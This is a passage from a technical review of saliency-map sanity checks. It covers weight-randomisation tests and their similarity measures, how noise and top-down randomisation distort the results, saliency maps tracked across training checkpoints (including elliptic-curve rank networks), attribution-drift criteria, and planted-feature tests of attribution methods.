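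The corrected test is also easier to pass. Unless differences cancel, $\Lambda(x)$ is nonzero even if the maps differ on only one task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge this. They still hold that an explanation should depend on the model, but doubt that this requirement is strong enough to distinguish between saliency methods.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that Integrated Gradients can fail a randomisation test on images and pass it on text. Its maps of photographs kept the outline of the image after randomisation. The text test used BERT, a language model the researchers had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, and the typical cosine similarity between the scores before and after randomisation was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers with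 no visible structure, and the word's score is a sum over that list, in which positive and negative parts tend to cancel.

### Measures that disagree

The first dispute about similarity scores began before the main paper on sanity checks appeared. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly replied to the workshop paper, which had reported that Integrated Gradients maps hardly change when the weights are randomised. As explained earlier, the black pixels of an MNIST digit are enough to raise the rank correlation of absolute scores close to 1.

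Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison using only the pixels that are not black. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. A correlation of about that size would be expected even if the gradients were unrelated, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness and both maps share the same image. When they multiplied the digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors, the average correlation was 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero, as it did in the later tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

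Sundararajan and Taly also criticise the way researchers draw the maps. Scaling each heatmap to the full range of brightness hides its overall strength. The scores of Integrated Gradients add up to the change in the network's output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness, and this sum approached zero as more layers became random. Two equally bright heatmaps can therefore represent a confident prediction and almost no prediction. They claim to have shown only that these results don't count against Integrated Gradients, not that the method is trustworthy.

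Multiplying by the input affects some similarity measures more than others. Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for Inception with and without the factor $(x_i - x_i')$. Leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps, so much of that similarity came from the input image. The rank correlation was near zero with or without the factor.

Two papers from 2026 contain sharper disagreements. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) developed SplitLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed. SplitLRP first rewrites the network as the difference between two networks without negative weights. Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of a trained VGG-16 and compared the maps from before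 and after.

| Method | Rank correlation (signed) | Histograms of gradients | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | about 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Rank correlation shows no change in SplitLRP's maps when layers are randomised and a fairly large change in DeepLIFT's, whereas SSIM shows a larger change in SplitLRP's. Rank correlation is the better guide here because a known mechanism explains its result. Repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices erases the pattern that comes from the top of the network, as in the 2-by-2 example in the last section. Zimmermann and Loho likewise attribute the result to the non-negative weights, which make the backward values grow so much that changes in the last layers hardly matter.

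A change in the scale of the saliency scores could alone explain the lower SSIM. If every score shrinks to 40 per cent of its former value, the order of the pixels stays the same and the rank correlation is 1. SSIM, however, multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for pattern and contrast. If we ignore two small constants, each term is $2 \times 0.4/(1 + 0.4^2) = 0.69$, so the SSIM is 0.48.

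Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, reports the opposite case, a high similarity score despite a complete change in the map. The network is a small vision transformer for medical images. It scores each of 196 patches and averages the scores to get the logit. A softmax over the patch scores produces a map of positive numbers. Angelakis randomised all the weights and compared the old and new maps for 28 images. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure of the test. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance.

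Any two positive, fairly even maps have a high cosine similarity. If the patch scores vary by about 20 per cent around their average, the cosine similarity of two unrelated maps is about $1/(1 + 0.2^2) = 0.96$. In the same experiment, Integrated Gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.628 but an overlap of 0.225. Angelakis calls it the most clearly sensitive method on all the measures, although by overlap it changed less than the network's own map. Overlap is the relevant measure for a doctor who looks only at the brightest patches.

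### How noise passes the test

Even an appropriate measure can reward a method for being noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, demonstrate this for SSIM. For corresponding patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, its term for pattern and contrast is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + k}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + k}$$

where $k$ is a small constant. If the patches are independent noise, the covariance is zero and this term almost vanishes, which makes the whole product tiny. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given means and when the covariance can't be negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected score. A method that returns random numbers therefore gets the best possible result.

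Noise can also help a method pass a randomisation test when its maps contain some signal. Suppose the maps combine a fixed pattern that does not depend on the weights with noise that differs between the trained and the random network. If the pattern has variance 1 and the noise has variance $v$, the two maps have a similarity of about $1/(1+v)$. Without noise, the similarity is 1 and the method fails. When $v = 9$, the similarity is 0.1 and the method passes easily, even though the only structure in its maps still does not depend on the weights.

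Shattered gradients are a natural source of such noise. Binder and colleagues argue that this helps explain why the plain gradient does so well in the tests, and that comparing similarity scores can't distinguish sensitivity to the weights from noise in the map.

### What top-down randomisation leaves in place

Cascading randomisation leaves some trained layers at the bottom of the network until its last stage. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the trained lower layers and $g$ for the randomised upper ones. If a pixel doesn't affect $\phi(x)$, it doesn't affect $f(x)$ either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map must therefore score that pixel near zero before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

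They illustrated this with LRP maps of a VGG-16 in which every layer above layer 12 was random. Across five random draws, smooth areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick stayed prominent. A map of the trained part alone, which explained the sum of its activations instead of a class score, already showed much the same division.

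Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives $n_L$ strong inputs and $n_S$ weak ones, and every strong input is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. Its weights are normally distributed with mean zero. If the strong inputs add a positive amount in total, the probability that the weak ones add at least as much is no more than

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

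With equal numbers of strong and weak inputs and $K = 10$, this is about 3 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent with a hundred weak inputs for every strong one. The result covers only a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on experiments for whole networks. It also concerns each input's contribution, which is its value multiplied by its weight. Gradient times input and LRP use such products, but the plain gradient uses only the weight, so the result is no reason to expect the plain gradient's map to survive.

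Skip connections preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a trained ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal had gone around the random layer. The part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection hardly changed, while the part that came through the random layer changed a lot but was weaker. A map that stays similar in this case is correct, because the network's scores have changed little.

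These arguments apply to partly randomised networks. Once the bottom layer is also random, no trained weights are left, and the remaining explanation for a similarity between the maps is the architecture's response to the image, including the tendency of untrained convolutional networks to respond to objects.

Binder and colleagues began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did clearly better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three. However, blurring alters detailed regions much more than smooth ones, which may bias the test towards methods that mark edges, so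 an edge detector would be a useful control. Binder and colleagues also note that such tests use partly implausible images and that the choice of alteration affects the result.

They conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect a method's maps at all, but that researchers should not use the size of the change to rank the methods that pass.

### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the procedure in response to these criticisms. Two of the changes come from earlier work. First, the tester keeps the signs of the scores and divides each map by the square root of its average squared score, instead of rescaling it by its smallest and largest values, which can depend on a few extreme pixels. Second, the tester randomises the layers from the bottom up, or all at once, so that no trained lower layers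 pass intact features to the random ones.

For the problem of noise, they propose two alternatives. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), works as follows:

1. Make 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise.
2. Compute a map of every copy with the trained network, and average these maps.
3. Do the same with the randomised network.
4. Measure the similarity of the two averages.

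Averaging removes some of the noise that would otherwise make a method look sensitive. In experiments with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the similarity rose strongly for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad and hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so the removed noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also changes the method being tested. When it is applied to the plain gradient, the test evaluates SmoothGrad instead, and a user who looks at unsmoothed maps still sees the noise.

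The second alternative, Efficient MPRT, does without a similarity measure. The tester sorts the scores of the trained network's map into $B$ bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The tester then randomises all the weights, computes the entropy $\hat\xi$ of the new map, and reports the relative increase, $(\hat\xi - \xi)/\xi$. For example, if 90 per cent of the pixels are in one bin and 10 per cent in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's scores are spread evenly over four bins, it is 1.39, and the result is about 3.3. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly.

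However, entropy ignores where the scores are. If a map highlights a dog before randomisation and an equally large patch of wall afterwards, the entropy is the same and the result is zero, although the map has changed completely. Efficient MPRT therefore measures something different from the original test.

Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was consistently best, and Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The theory of Nie and colleagues may explain why. Guided Backpropagation returns mainly outlines on a trained network and nearly the whole image on a random one, so randomising the network makes its scores more varied. The plain gradient is already noisy on a trained network, so randomisation can add less variation. If so, the new ranking reflects how orderly each method's maps are before randomisation.

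As a control, they included maps of random numbers. These generally ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one form of LRP.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results when the images or weights change slightly and different results when they change drastically. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and computed it for each test on 16 combinations of data set, network and group of saliency methods. Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine combinations and Smooth MPRT in the other seven, but each scored below the original test in four. All the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74. The revisions are modest improvements, and many of the differences are within the range of random variation.

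### Which of the original conclusions survive

Binder and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld, and Hedström and colleagues all still accept the principle behind the tests, that a map which doesn't depend on the weights can't explain what a network learned. All the methods that Hedström and colleagues examined meet this minimal standard, since their maps changed at least somewhat under randomisation.

The criticism of Guided Backpropagation still holds, but in a narrower form. The method's maps depend on the trained weights, and on suitable images they can show which object matters for the task. But they are still a poor guide to the upper layers and to why the network chose one class over another. That conclusion rests on the calculations and experiments of Nie and colleagues, so it doesn't depend on the choice of similarity score.

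The conclusion about Integrated Gradients is wrong as a claim about the method, because its signed scores change when the weights do. But the warning against trusting the outlines in heatmaps of absolute scores is still valid.

Researchers should stop ranking saliency methods by how far the similarity falls. The plain gradient's low scores come partly from noise, and the ranking can change with the measure, the images and the direction of randomisation.

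If an activation heatmap covers the object at an early checkpoint, the network may still not have learned anything, because an untrained convolutional network can produce a similar heatmap. Interpreting the heatmap therefore requires comparing it with the one from step 0 of the same run.

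## Maps followed through training, checkpoint by checkpoint

Researchers can track how a saliency map changes during training by saving checkpoints and computing the map for the same inputs at each one. This shows when the map changes, but to tell whether it also becomes more correct, they need to know independently which parts of the input the network should use. The most detailed recent example comes from number theory, where mathematicians have that knowledge.

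### A task with a known pattern

In *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao Sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for Elliptic Curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to predict the rank of an elliptic curve. As in the tutorial by Howard and colleagues, each curve is represented by a list with one number per prime. Here, though, the numbers lie between −1 and 1 and the rank can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. They used four data sets, each with about 37,000 to 40,000 curves and a different range of the conductor, a measure of a curve's complexity. Accuracy on new curves was between 96.6 and 99.8 per cent.

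Mathematicians already knew two patterns in such lists that help to predict the rank. Murmurations are waves that appear in averages over many curves with similar conductors. He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, give averages for conductors between 200 and 400, before any scaling:

| Prime | 5 | 13 | 29 | 53 | 83 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves of even rank | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.04 | −1.48 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
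| Curves of odd rank | −1.10 | −2.26 | −0.97 | 1.51 | −0.19 | −1.79 |

The two groups mostly move in opposite directions, and each changes sign along the list. The other pattern is the Mestre–Nagao sum, an older formula that adds up the whole list using fixed weights of the same sign. The weight for prime $p$ is proportional to $\log(p)/\sqrt{p}$, which is largest at 7 and falls to about an eighth of that at the last prime below 10,000.

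At each checkpoint, Bieri and colleagues took the same 3,000 test curves and computed the derivative of the predicted rank's logit with respect to every number in the list. They averaged these gradient maps over all curves with the same predicted rank and divided each average by its largest absolute value.

In the earliest epochs, the networks predicted the same rank for every curve, and the random initialisation determined which one. This is the initial guessing bias described earlier. The maps for ranks 0 and 1 then showed waves like the murmurations. In the data set with the smallest conductors, the waves later faded, and the map for rank 0 increasingly emphasised small primes, much like the Mestre–Nagao weights. The map for rank 2 took a similar shape with the opposite sign. But in the data set with the largest conductors, the waves in the rank-1 map remained prominent until the last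 epoch.

The visible pattern also depends on which inputs the network receives. The waves stretch in proportion to the conductor, so for conductors around 300,000, the primes below 10,000 cover only a small part of the waves. Networks trained on those primes alone had wavy maps only for the smallest conductors. When Bieri and colleagues extended the lists of primes to match the conductors, waves appeared in all four data sets, but accuracy fell. For the largest conductors, it fell from 98.3 per cent to 96.6 per cent.

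### Why the early map follows the class averages

The explanation that Bieri and colleagues give for the early waves starts from a linear score with weights close to zero. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the model initially gives each a probability of ½. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then changes the weights of class 1 by

$$\Delta w_1 = \eta \cdot \text{average of } (t_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})\,x = \frac{\eta}{4}\left(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0\right)$$

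where $t_1$ is 1 for examples of class 1 and 0 for the others, and $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the average inputs of the two classes. The learned part of the map is therefore proportional to the difference between the class averages. For ranks 0 and 1, that difference is the murmuration pattern. In a plot for conductors between 100,000 and 110,000, the early rank-1 map and the difference between the averages match clearly, after smoothing the map over 25 neighbouring primes and rescaling the difference.

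This derivation is only a rough guide to the actual networks, because they are not linear and they train with Adam, whose first step largely ignores the size of each weight's gradient. Bieri and colleagues tested how nearly linear the networks are on 1,000 curves. In the first three epochs, the median error of a linear approximation was at most 2.4 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest class scores. The approximation also chose the same rank as the network for every curve, but such agreement is easy to achieve when a network predicts the same rank for every curve, because constant terms decide the outcome. Throughout training, the median error was between about 30 and 100 per cent of the change in score that the inputs cause. The match between the two curves is therefore better evidence than the linearity test.

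A small example shows why a later map can differ from the class averages. Suppose pixel 1 equals the label plus a disturbance, and pixel 2 equals the disturbance alone, like glare that falls on both pixels. The label and the disturbance are independent, and each is +1 or −1, so the class averages differ only at pixel 1. After one step of logistic regression from zero weights, with step size 1, the gradient map is (0.5, 0).

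This map is correct, because the model uses only pixel 1 at this point. But in half the images the disturbance cancels the label, so pixel 1 is zero and the model can't classify them. The better solution is to subtract pixel 2 from pixel 1. The map is (0.77, −0.12) after two steps, (1.76, −1.07) after ten and about (6.4, −5.8) after 1,000, and its direction approaches (1, −1). The finished model relies on both pixels almost equally, so someone who judged it by the map from the first step would wrongly conclude that pixel 2 doesn't matter.

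An early map can therefore faithfully describe a simpler solution that the network later replaces, which is a different problem from initialisation noise. It can even be more useful than a later map for some purposes. He and colleagues note that the familiar Mestre–Nagao sums ultimately dominate the signals from saliency curves, so a mathematician who looked only at the finished network could have missed the murmurations, which were the new discovery. Bieri and colleagues think it conceivable that someone could have predicted the murmurations from the early maps.

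### Ruling out a change in the groups

Each of these maps averages the curves with a given predicted rank, and the predictions change during training, so the average could change even if the gradients for each curve stayed the same. To control for this, Bieri and colleagues recomputed all the maps with the 3,000 curves grouped by true rank, which never changes. The rank-1 map from this grouping is the one that matches the murmurations in the early epochs, so curves moving between groups can't explain that match.

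The control is slightly incomplete because they still differentiate the logit of each curve's predicted rank. If a curve's prediction changes from 0 to 1, the curve stays in the same group, but its contribution switches from one logit to another. This matters mainly in the early epochs, when many predictions are still wrong. Fixing the class as well as the group would solve this.

In another experiment, which used no gradients, Bieri and colleagues generated 500,000 random lists that imitate the statistics of real curves but almost certainly don't belong to any curve in the data. They gave these lists to a trained network, sorted them by predicted rank and averaged each group. The averages for ranks 0, 1 and 2 separated clearly, much as the averages of real curves do. The network therefore associates these patterns with the ranks, whether or not the saliency maps are accurate for individual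 curves.

### From noise to a smooth curve

The tutorial network of Howard and colleagues shows an earlier stage of a similar process. Its data set contains 17,340 curves with conductors up to 3,000. The map is still noise at epoch 1. At epoch 4 it is smooth, with waves at primes below about 4,000, and by epoch 7 most of the sensitivity lies below about 2,000. These epoch numbers are not comparable with those of Bieri and colleagues, because an epoch has 27 steps here and ten in their work.

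This concentration on small primes fits both known patterns, because the Mestre–Nagao weights are largest there too. Howard and colleagues caution that the map shows only that the network gives weight to the region where the known signal is strongest, not that it discovered murmurations by itself.

They also point out that the maps for the two ranks become near mirror images of each other, as one would expect in a two-class problem. Updates from the loss don't change the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, so the two classes always receive opposite updates, even if the labels are random. The random starting weights have no such symmetry, so mirror-image maps suggest that the learned part of the map has become larger than the random part. The comparison with the class averages is still needed to show that the learned part is informative.

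The smoothness of the maps also needs to be interpreted with caution, because Howard and colleagues attribute it to the convolutional architecture and say that a fully connected network would not produce it. A fully connected network of almost the same size reached 99.13 per cent accuracy on new curves, compared with 99.88 per cent for the convolutional one. A ragged map from such a network would therefore not show that it had failed to learn the task.

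### Attribution drift and a rule for stability

For most tasks there is no known pattern to compare a map with, so researchers may ask only whether the map has stopped changing. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measures this for language models. The inputs are texts, and each token (a word or part of a word) gets an importance score from gradient times input, computed on the list of numbers that represents the token. The method takes the absolute values of the scores and divides them by their sum. Attribution drift at epoch $t$ is then

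$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\Bigl[1 - \rho\bigl(E_t(x),\, E_{t-1}(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $P$ is a fixed set of texts, $E_t(x)$ is the list of scores for text $x$ after epoch $t$, and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. Drift is 0 if the order of the tokens stays the same and about 1 if the old and new orders are unrelated.

The stabilisation point is the first epoch at which the average drift over a short window of $w$ epochs is no higher than a threshold $\tau$:

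$$\text{stabilisation point} = \min\Bigl\{t : \frac{D_t + \dots + D_{t+w-1}}{w} \le \tau\Bigr\}$$

The threshold is the median of all the drift values in the run. Dhayalkar argues that this avoids tuning it on other data.

The experiments used two small pretrained models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two tasks: telling positive from negative film reviews, and deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each run lasted five epochs, and drift was measured on 500 texts with a two-epoch window. With three random seeds per setting, the stabilisation point was epoch 3 in every run. Average accuracy at that point was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions stabilise early, by the time accuracy levels off.

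However, the rule itself almost guarantees this answer. Five epochs give only four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If they fall steadily, the median is the average of the middle two, $(D_3 + D_4)/2$, which is exactly the average of the window that starts at epoch 3. The window that starts at epoch 2 has a higher average. The result is therefore always epoch 3, regardless of how large the drift is. Some invented values illustrate this:

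| Drift at epochs 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Threshold | Stabilisation point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.30, 0.05, 0.01, 0.001 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.25 | 2 |

In the first row, the order of the tokens still changes drastically at every epoch. In the last row, the attributions change more each time, and by the rule they count as stable even sooner. The answer is 3 whenever the drift at epoch 2 is the highest of the four and the drift at epoch 3 is not the lowest, even if the drift doesn't fall steadily.

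The measured stabilisation epoch also depends on when the run ends. With steadily falling drift and a window of two, a run of 11 epochs is judged to stabilise at epoch 6 and a run of 101 epochs at epoch 51, even if the first 11 epochs are identical in both. The 24 runs, half of them with the planted shortcut described below, are therefore weak evidence of when the attributions settled. A threshold chosen before training would avoid this problem, which matters if drift is used to decide when to end a saliency warm-up.

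Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a similar relative threshold in *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, a study of models that predict whether immune-cell receptors bind to protein fragments. They call an input active at the checkpoints where its importance is high compared with its values during the rest of the run. Every input is therefore active at some point, even if its importance is always negligible. They use a separate, absolute threshold to decide which group of inputs dominates.

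Even with a fixed threshold, drift measures the speed of change, not the total amount. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.98, so drift is 0.02, and the changes are independent. After 50 epochs, the correlation with the original map is about $0.98^{50}$, or 0.36. Drift also falls if the training program reduces the step size, as many programs do towards the end of a run. Comparing each map with one from many epochs earlier would reveal slow changes that comparing neighbours misses, such as the fading of the empty pixel in the three-pixel example.

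### A stable map of a planted shortcut

Dhayalkar also tested what the attributions do when a model learns a shortcut. In 80 per cent of the training texts, an artificial token at the beginning gave away the label. The validation texts had no such token. The stabilisation point was again epoch 3 in every run, and the artificial token's share of the total attribution peaked near that epoch. The attributions thus met the stability criterion at about the time the models relied on the shortcut most.

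Validation accuracy remained fairly high, peaking between 84.6 and 90.6 per cent. It was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than for the same models trained on clean texts, but someone with only the spoiled data couldn't have made that comparison. The drift curve didn't identify the shortcut either. The shortcut was visible in the share of attribution on the artificial token, but Dhayalkar could calculate that share only by knowing which token to look for.

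### Does attribution rise with accuracy?

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, used planted features to test saliency methods on images. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered every image that had received one of the labels. Depending on the experiment, they blurred the outer part, darkened the centre, shifted the colours in a stripe, added noise to a stripe, or printed a small watermark. Since the original photographs contain no information about the random labels, a network can beat chance on new images only by using the alteration.

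For each map, they calculated the share of the total absolute score that falls in the region where the alteration can appear:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{region}} |s_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |s_i|}$$

They used the same region for both classes, because a missing watermark is also evidence about the label. The networks were ResNet-34s trained from random weights. The five methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and LIME, which alters parts of the image and fits a linear model to the changes in the output.

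Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Even for these, no method consistently gave the region a share close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, giving an average share of 69 per cent to regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. The methods usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

Zhou and colleagues then computed the same share at checkpoints during training. A network must rely more on the alteration as its accuracy rises, so they expected the share to grow too. It grew consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy, even though the networks were certainly learning to use the alterations. With 200 test images, for example, guessing would get at least 60 per cent right only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the methods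 do not reflect the growing reliance.

The expectation of a share near 100 per cent is too strict for gradient maps, though. Accuracy depends only on which class has the higher score, while the gradient describes everything that affects the score. Take a linear model with one planted pixel $m$, which equals the label, and 100 irrelevant pixels $n_i$, each +1 or −1 at random:

$$f = a\,m + 0.1\,(n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_{100})$$

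With $a = 5$, the irrelevant pixels almost never outweigh the planted one, so accuracy is nearly 100 per cent. But the irrelevant pixels' absolute weights add up to 10, so the planted pixel's share of the total is only 5/15, or 33 per cent. The gradient map is exact, and the low share correctly reflects the irrelevant pixels' many small influences on the score, which hardly ever change the decision.

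This can explain a low share better than it can explain the missing trend. With $a = 2$, the accuracy is about 98 per cent and the share is 17 per cent, so the share still rises as the model relies more on the planted pixel. In a deep network, the influence of the irrelevant pixels may grow at the same time, for instance if the network memorises training images with random labels. The flat curves could therefore come from the saliency methods, the networks, or both.

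### Image classifiers and a language model

Two other studies from 2026 track attributions other than pixel gradients. In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) computed Grad-CAM maps at checkpoints every 40 steps while a ResNet-50 learned to recognise handwritten digits. They sorted the network's internal features into 32 recurring patterns, such as a particular corner or stroke, and tracked each pattern's Grad-CAM score. The network learned to tell a 7 from a 2 or a 6 early in training, and from a 1 or a 9 only later.

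When Li and colleagues retrained the network from scratch, it separated 7s from 2s using a spot at the top centre of the digit instead of the corner on the right. The second network also mistook more 7s for 2s. They attribute the difference to the order of the training images, but two runs are too few to establish this, and different starting weights could have the same effect. Their list of patterns also comes from the finished network, so it may omit a feature that mattered only at an early checkpoint, like the early solution in the glare example.

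In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from its later stages of training. They used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to explain why the model preferred a wrong token to a correct one. They collected cases where the model failed to follow instructions after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then calculated attributions for the same cases at later checkpoints. The attributions shifted most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and shifted again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed them less.

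The shifts coincided with falls in the model's preference for the wrong token. This is partly expected, because the attribution scores divide that preference among the input tokens. Tan and colleagues' choice of cases may also exaggerate the first shift. They picked texts on which the model failed at step 1,000, so it probably failed only narrowly on some of them and would have succeeded at almost any other checkpoint. Choosing cases at a later checkpoint and following them forwards and backwards through training would show how much of the shift is due to this selection.

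### A changing network or an unreliable method

When a map changes between two checkpoints, the network may have started to use different evidence, or the method may have reacted strongly to a minor change in the network. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) show how hard it is to tell these two causes apart. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared the maps from epoch 8, when most of each network was still frozen in its pretrained state, with those from epoch 19, after fine-tuning. They kept only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both checkpoints, which ruled out corrected mistakes as a cause of any change in the maps.

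They used two variants of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which combine the gradients at an internal layer in different ways. The table gives the average overlap between the areas highlighted at the two checkpoints, calculated as the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in at least one.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
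| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

With the same checkpoints and images, InceptionV3 seems the most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. For COVID-19 X-rays, the overlap for InceptionV3 was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other.

The results also depend on the similarity measure. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest overlap between the old and new maps of the three networks, but also the lowest correlation, 0.220. The overlap counts every cell that scores above a fifth of the map's range, which can include most of the image. Two unrelated maps that each highlight 80 per cent of the image have an expected overlap of 0.64/0.96, or 0.67. Overlap can therefore be high even when the scores within the highlighted area have changed a lot.

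*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) uses checkpoints to evaluate the saliency methods themselves. A method scores better if its maps for an earlier checkpoint and the finished network are less similar when the two make different predictions for an image. The method must also give similar maps for flipped or recoloured copies of an image when the prediction stays the same, which prevents pure noise from scoring well.

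A new prediction may not require a new map. A network that first mistakes one species of sparrow for another, and later gets it right, may rely on the bird's head both times. A faithful map would then highlight the same place, and Daroya and colleagues would count this against the saliency method. To judge the method, they need to know how much the network has changed. Anyone who infers that change from the maps must already trust the method.

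Intervening on the input can break this circularity. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, for example, one could remove the watermark at every checkpoint and record how much the network's score changes. If the effect grows while the watermark's share of the saliency map stays flat, the map is missing a real change in the network. If both stay flat, there is no such change for the map to show.

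## Errors that remain after convergence

A fully trained network that performs well can still have a misleading saliency map. Some researchers have shown this by adding pixels they know to be irrelevant and checking whether the map ignores them. Others have trained the same network many times from different random starts and compared the maps.

### A patch that carries no information

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels. Because the patch never varied, it couldn't help to tell the classes apart. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached 73.1 per cent accuracy on test images, compared with 74.6 per cent for the same architecture trained on unaltered images. The first network's gradient maps were clearly and consistently non-zero on the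 patch across the test images.

Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful. In this report's terms, the maps are not task-informative at the patch but are still faithful to the network's local slope. The patch never varies during training, so being sensitive to it causes no errors, and the same filters scan the patch and the rest of the image. Using a different random patch in every image would be a harder test, because sensitivity to the patch would then cause more mistakes.

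Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features as they pass through its layers. A ReLU passes on any positive value, whether or not it matters for the decision. To test this, they took 100 correctly classified images, marked the object in each, and switched off internal activations in random order, either on the object or on the background. Switching off the object's activations reduced the correct class's lead much more than switching off the background's. But judging by eye, they found that the layers seemed to let through background features about as often as object features.

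RectGrad changes the backward pass. At each ReLU, it lets a gradient through only if the unit's activation multiplied by that gradient exceeds a threshold, usually set so that only the top 2 per cent of units pass. One version of RectGrad gave the patch the lowest total score of all the methods tested. This is partly a result of its design, since discarding most of the gradient leaves little on any weakly used region.

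In a stronger test, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in all the images with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels replaced. A smaller area means the replaced pixels mattered more. The area was 0.5568 for the plain gradient, 0.5562 for pixels chosen at random, and 0.5385 for RectGrad. By this measure, the gradient map of a trained network was no better than chance at finding informative pixels, and RectGrad was only slightly better.

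### Digits that could have been elsewhere

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed images in which one part does not help the network predict the label. Each image in their BlockMNIST data set consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains the same square crossed by lines in both classes. The digit is on top in half the images.

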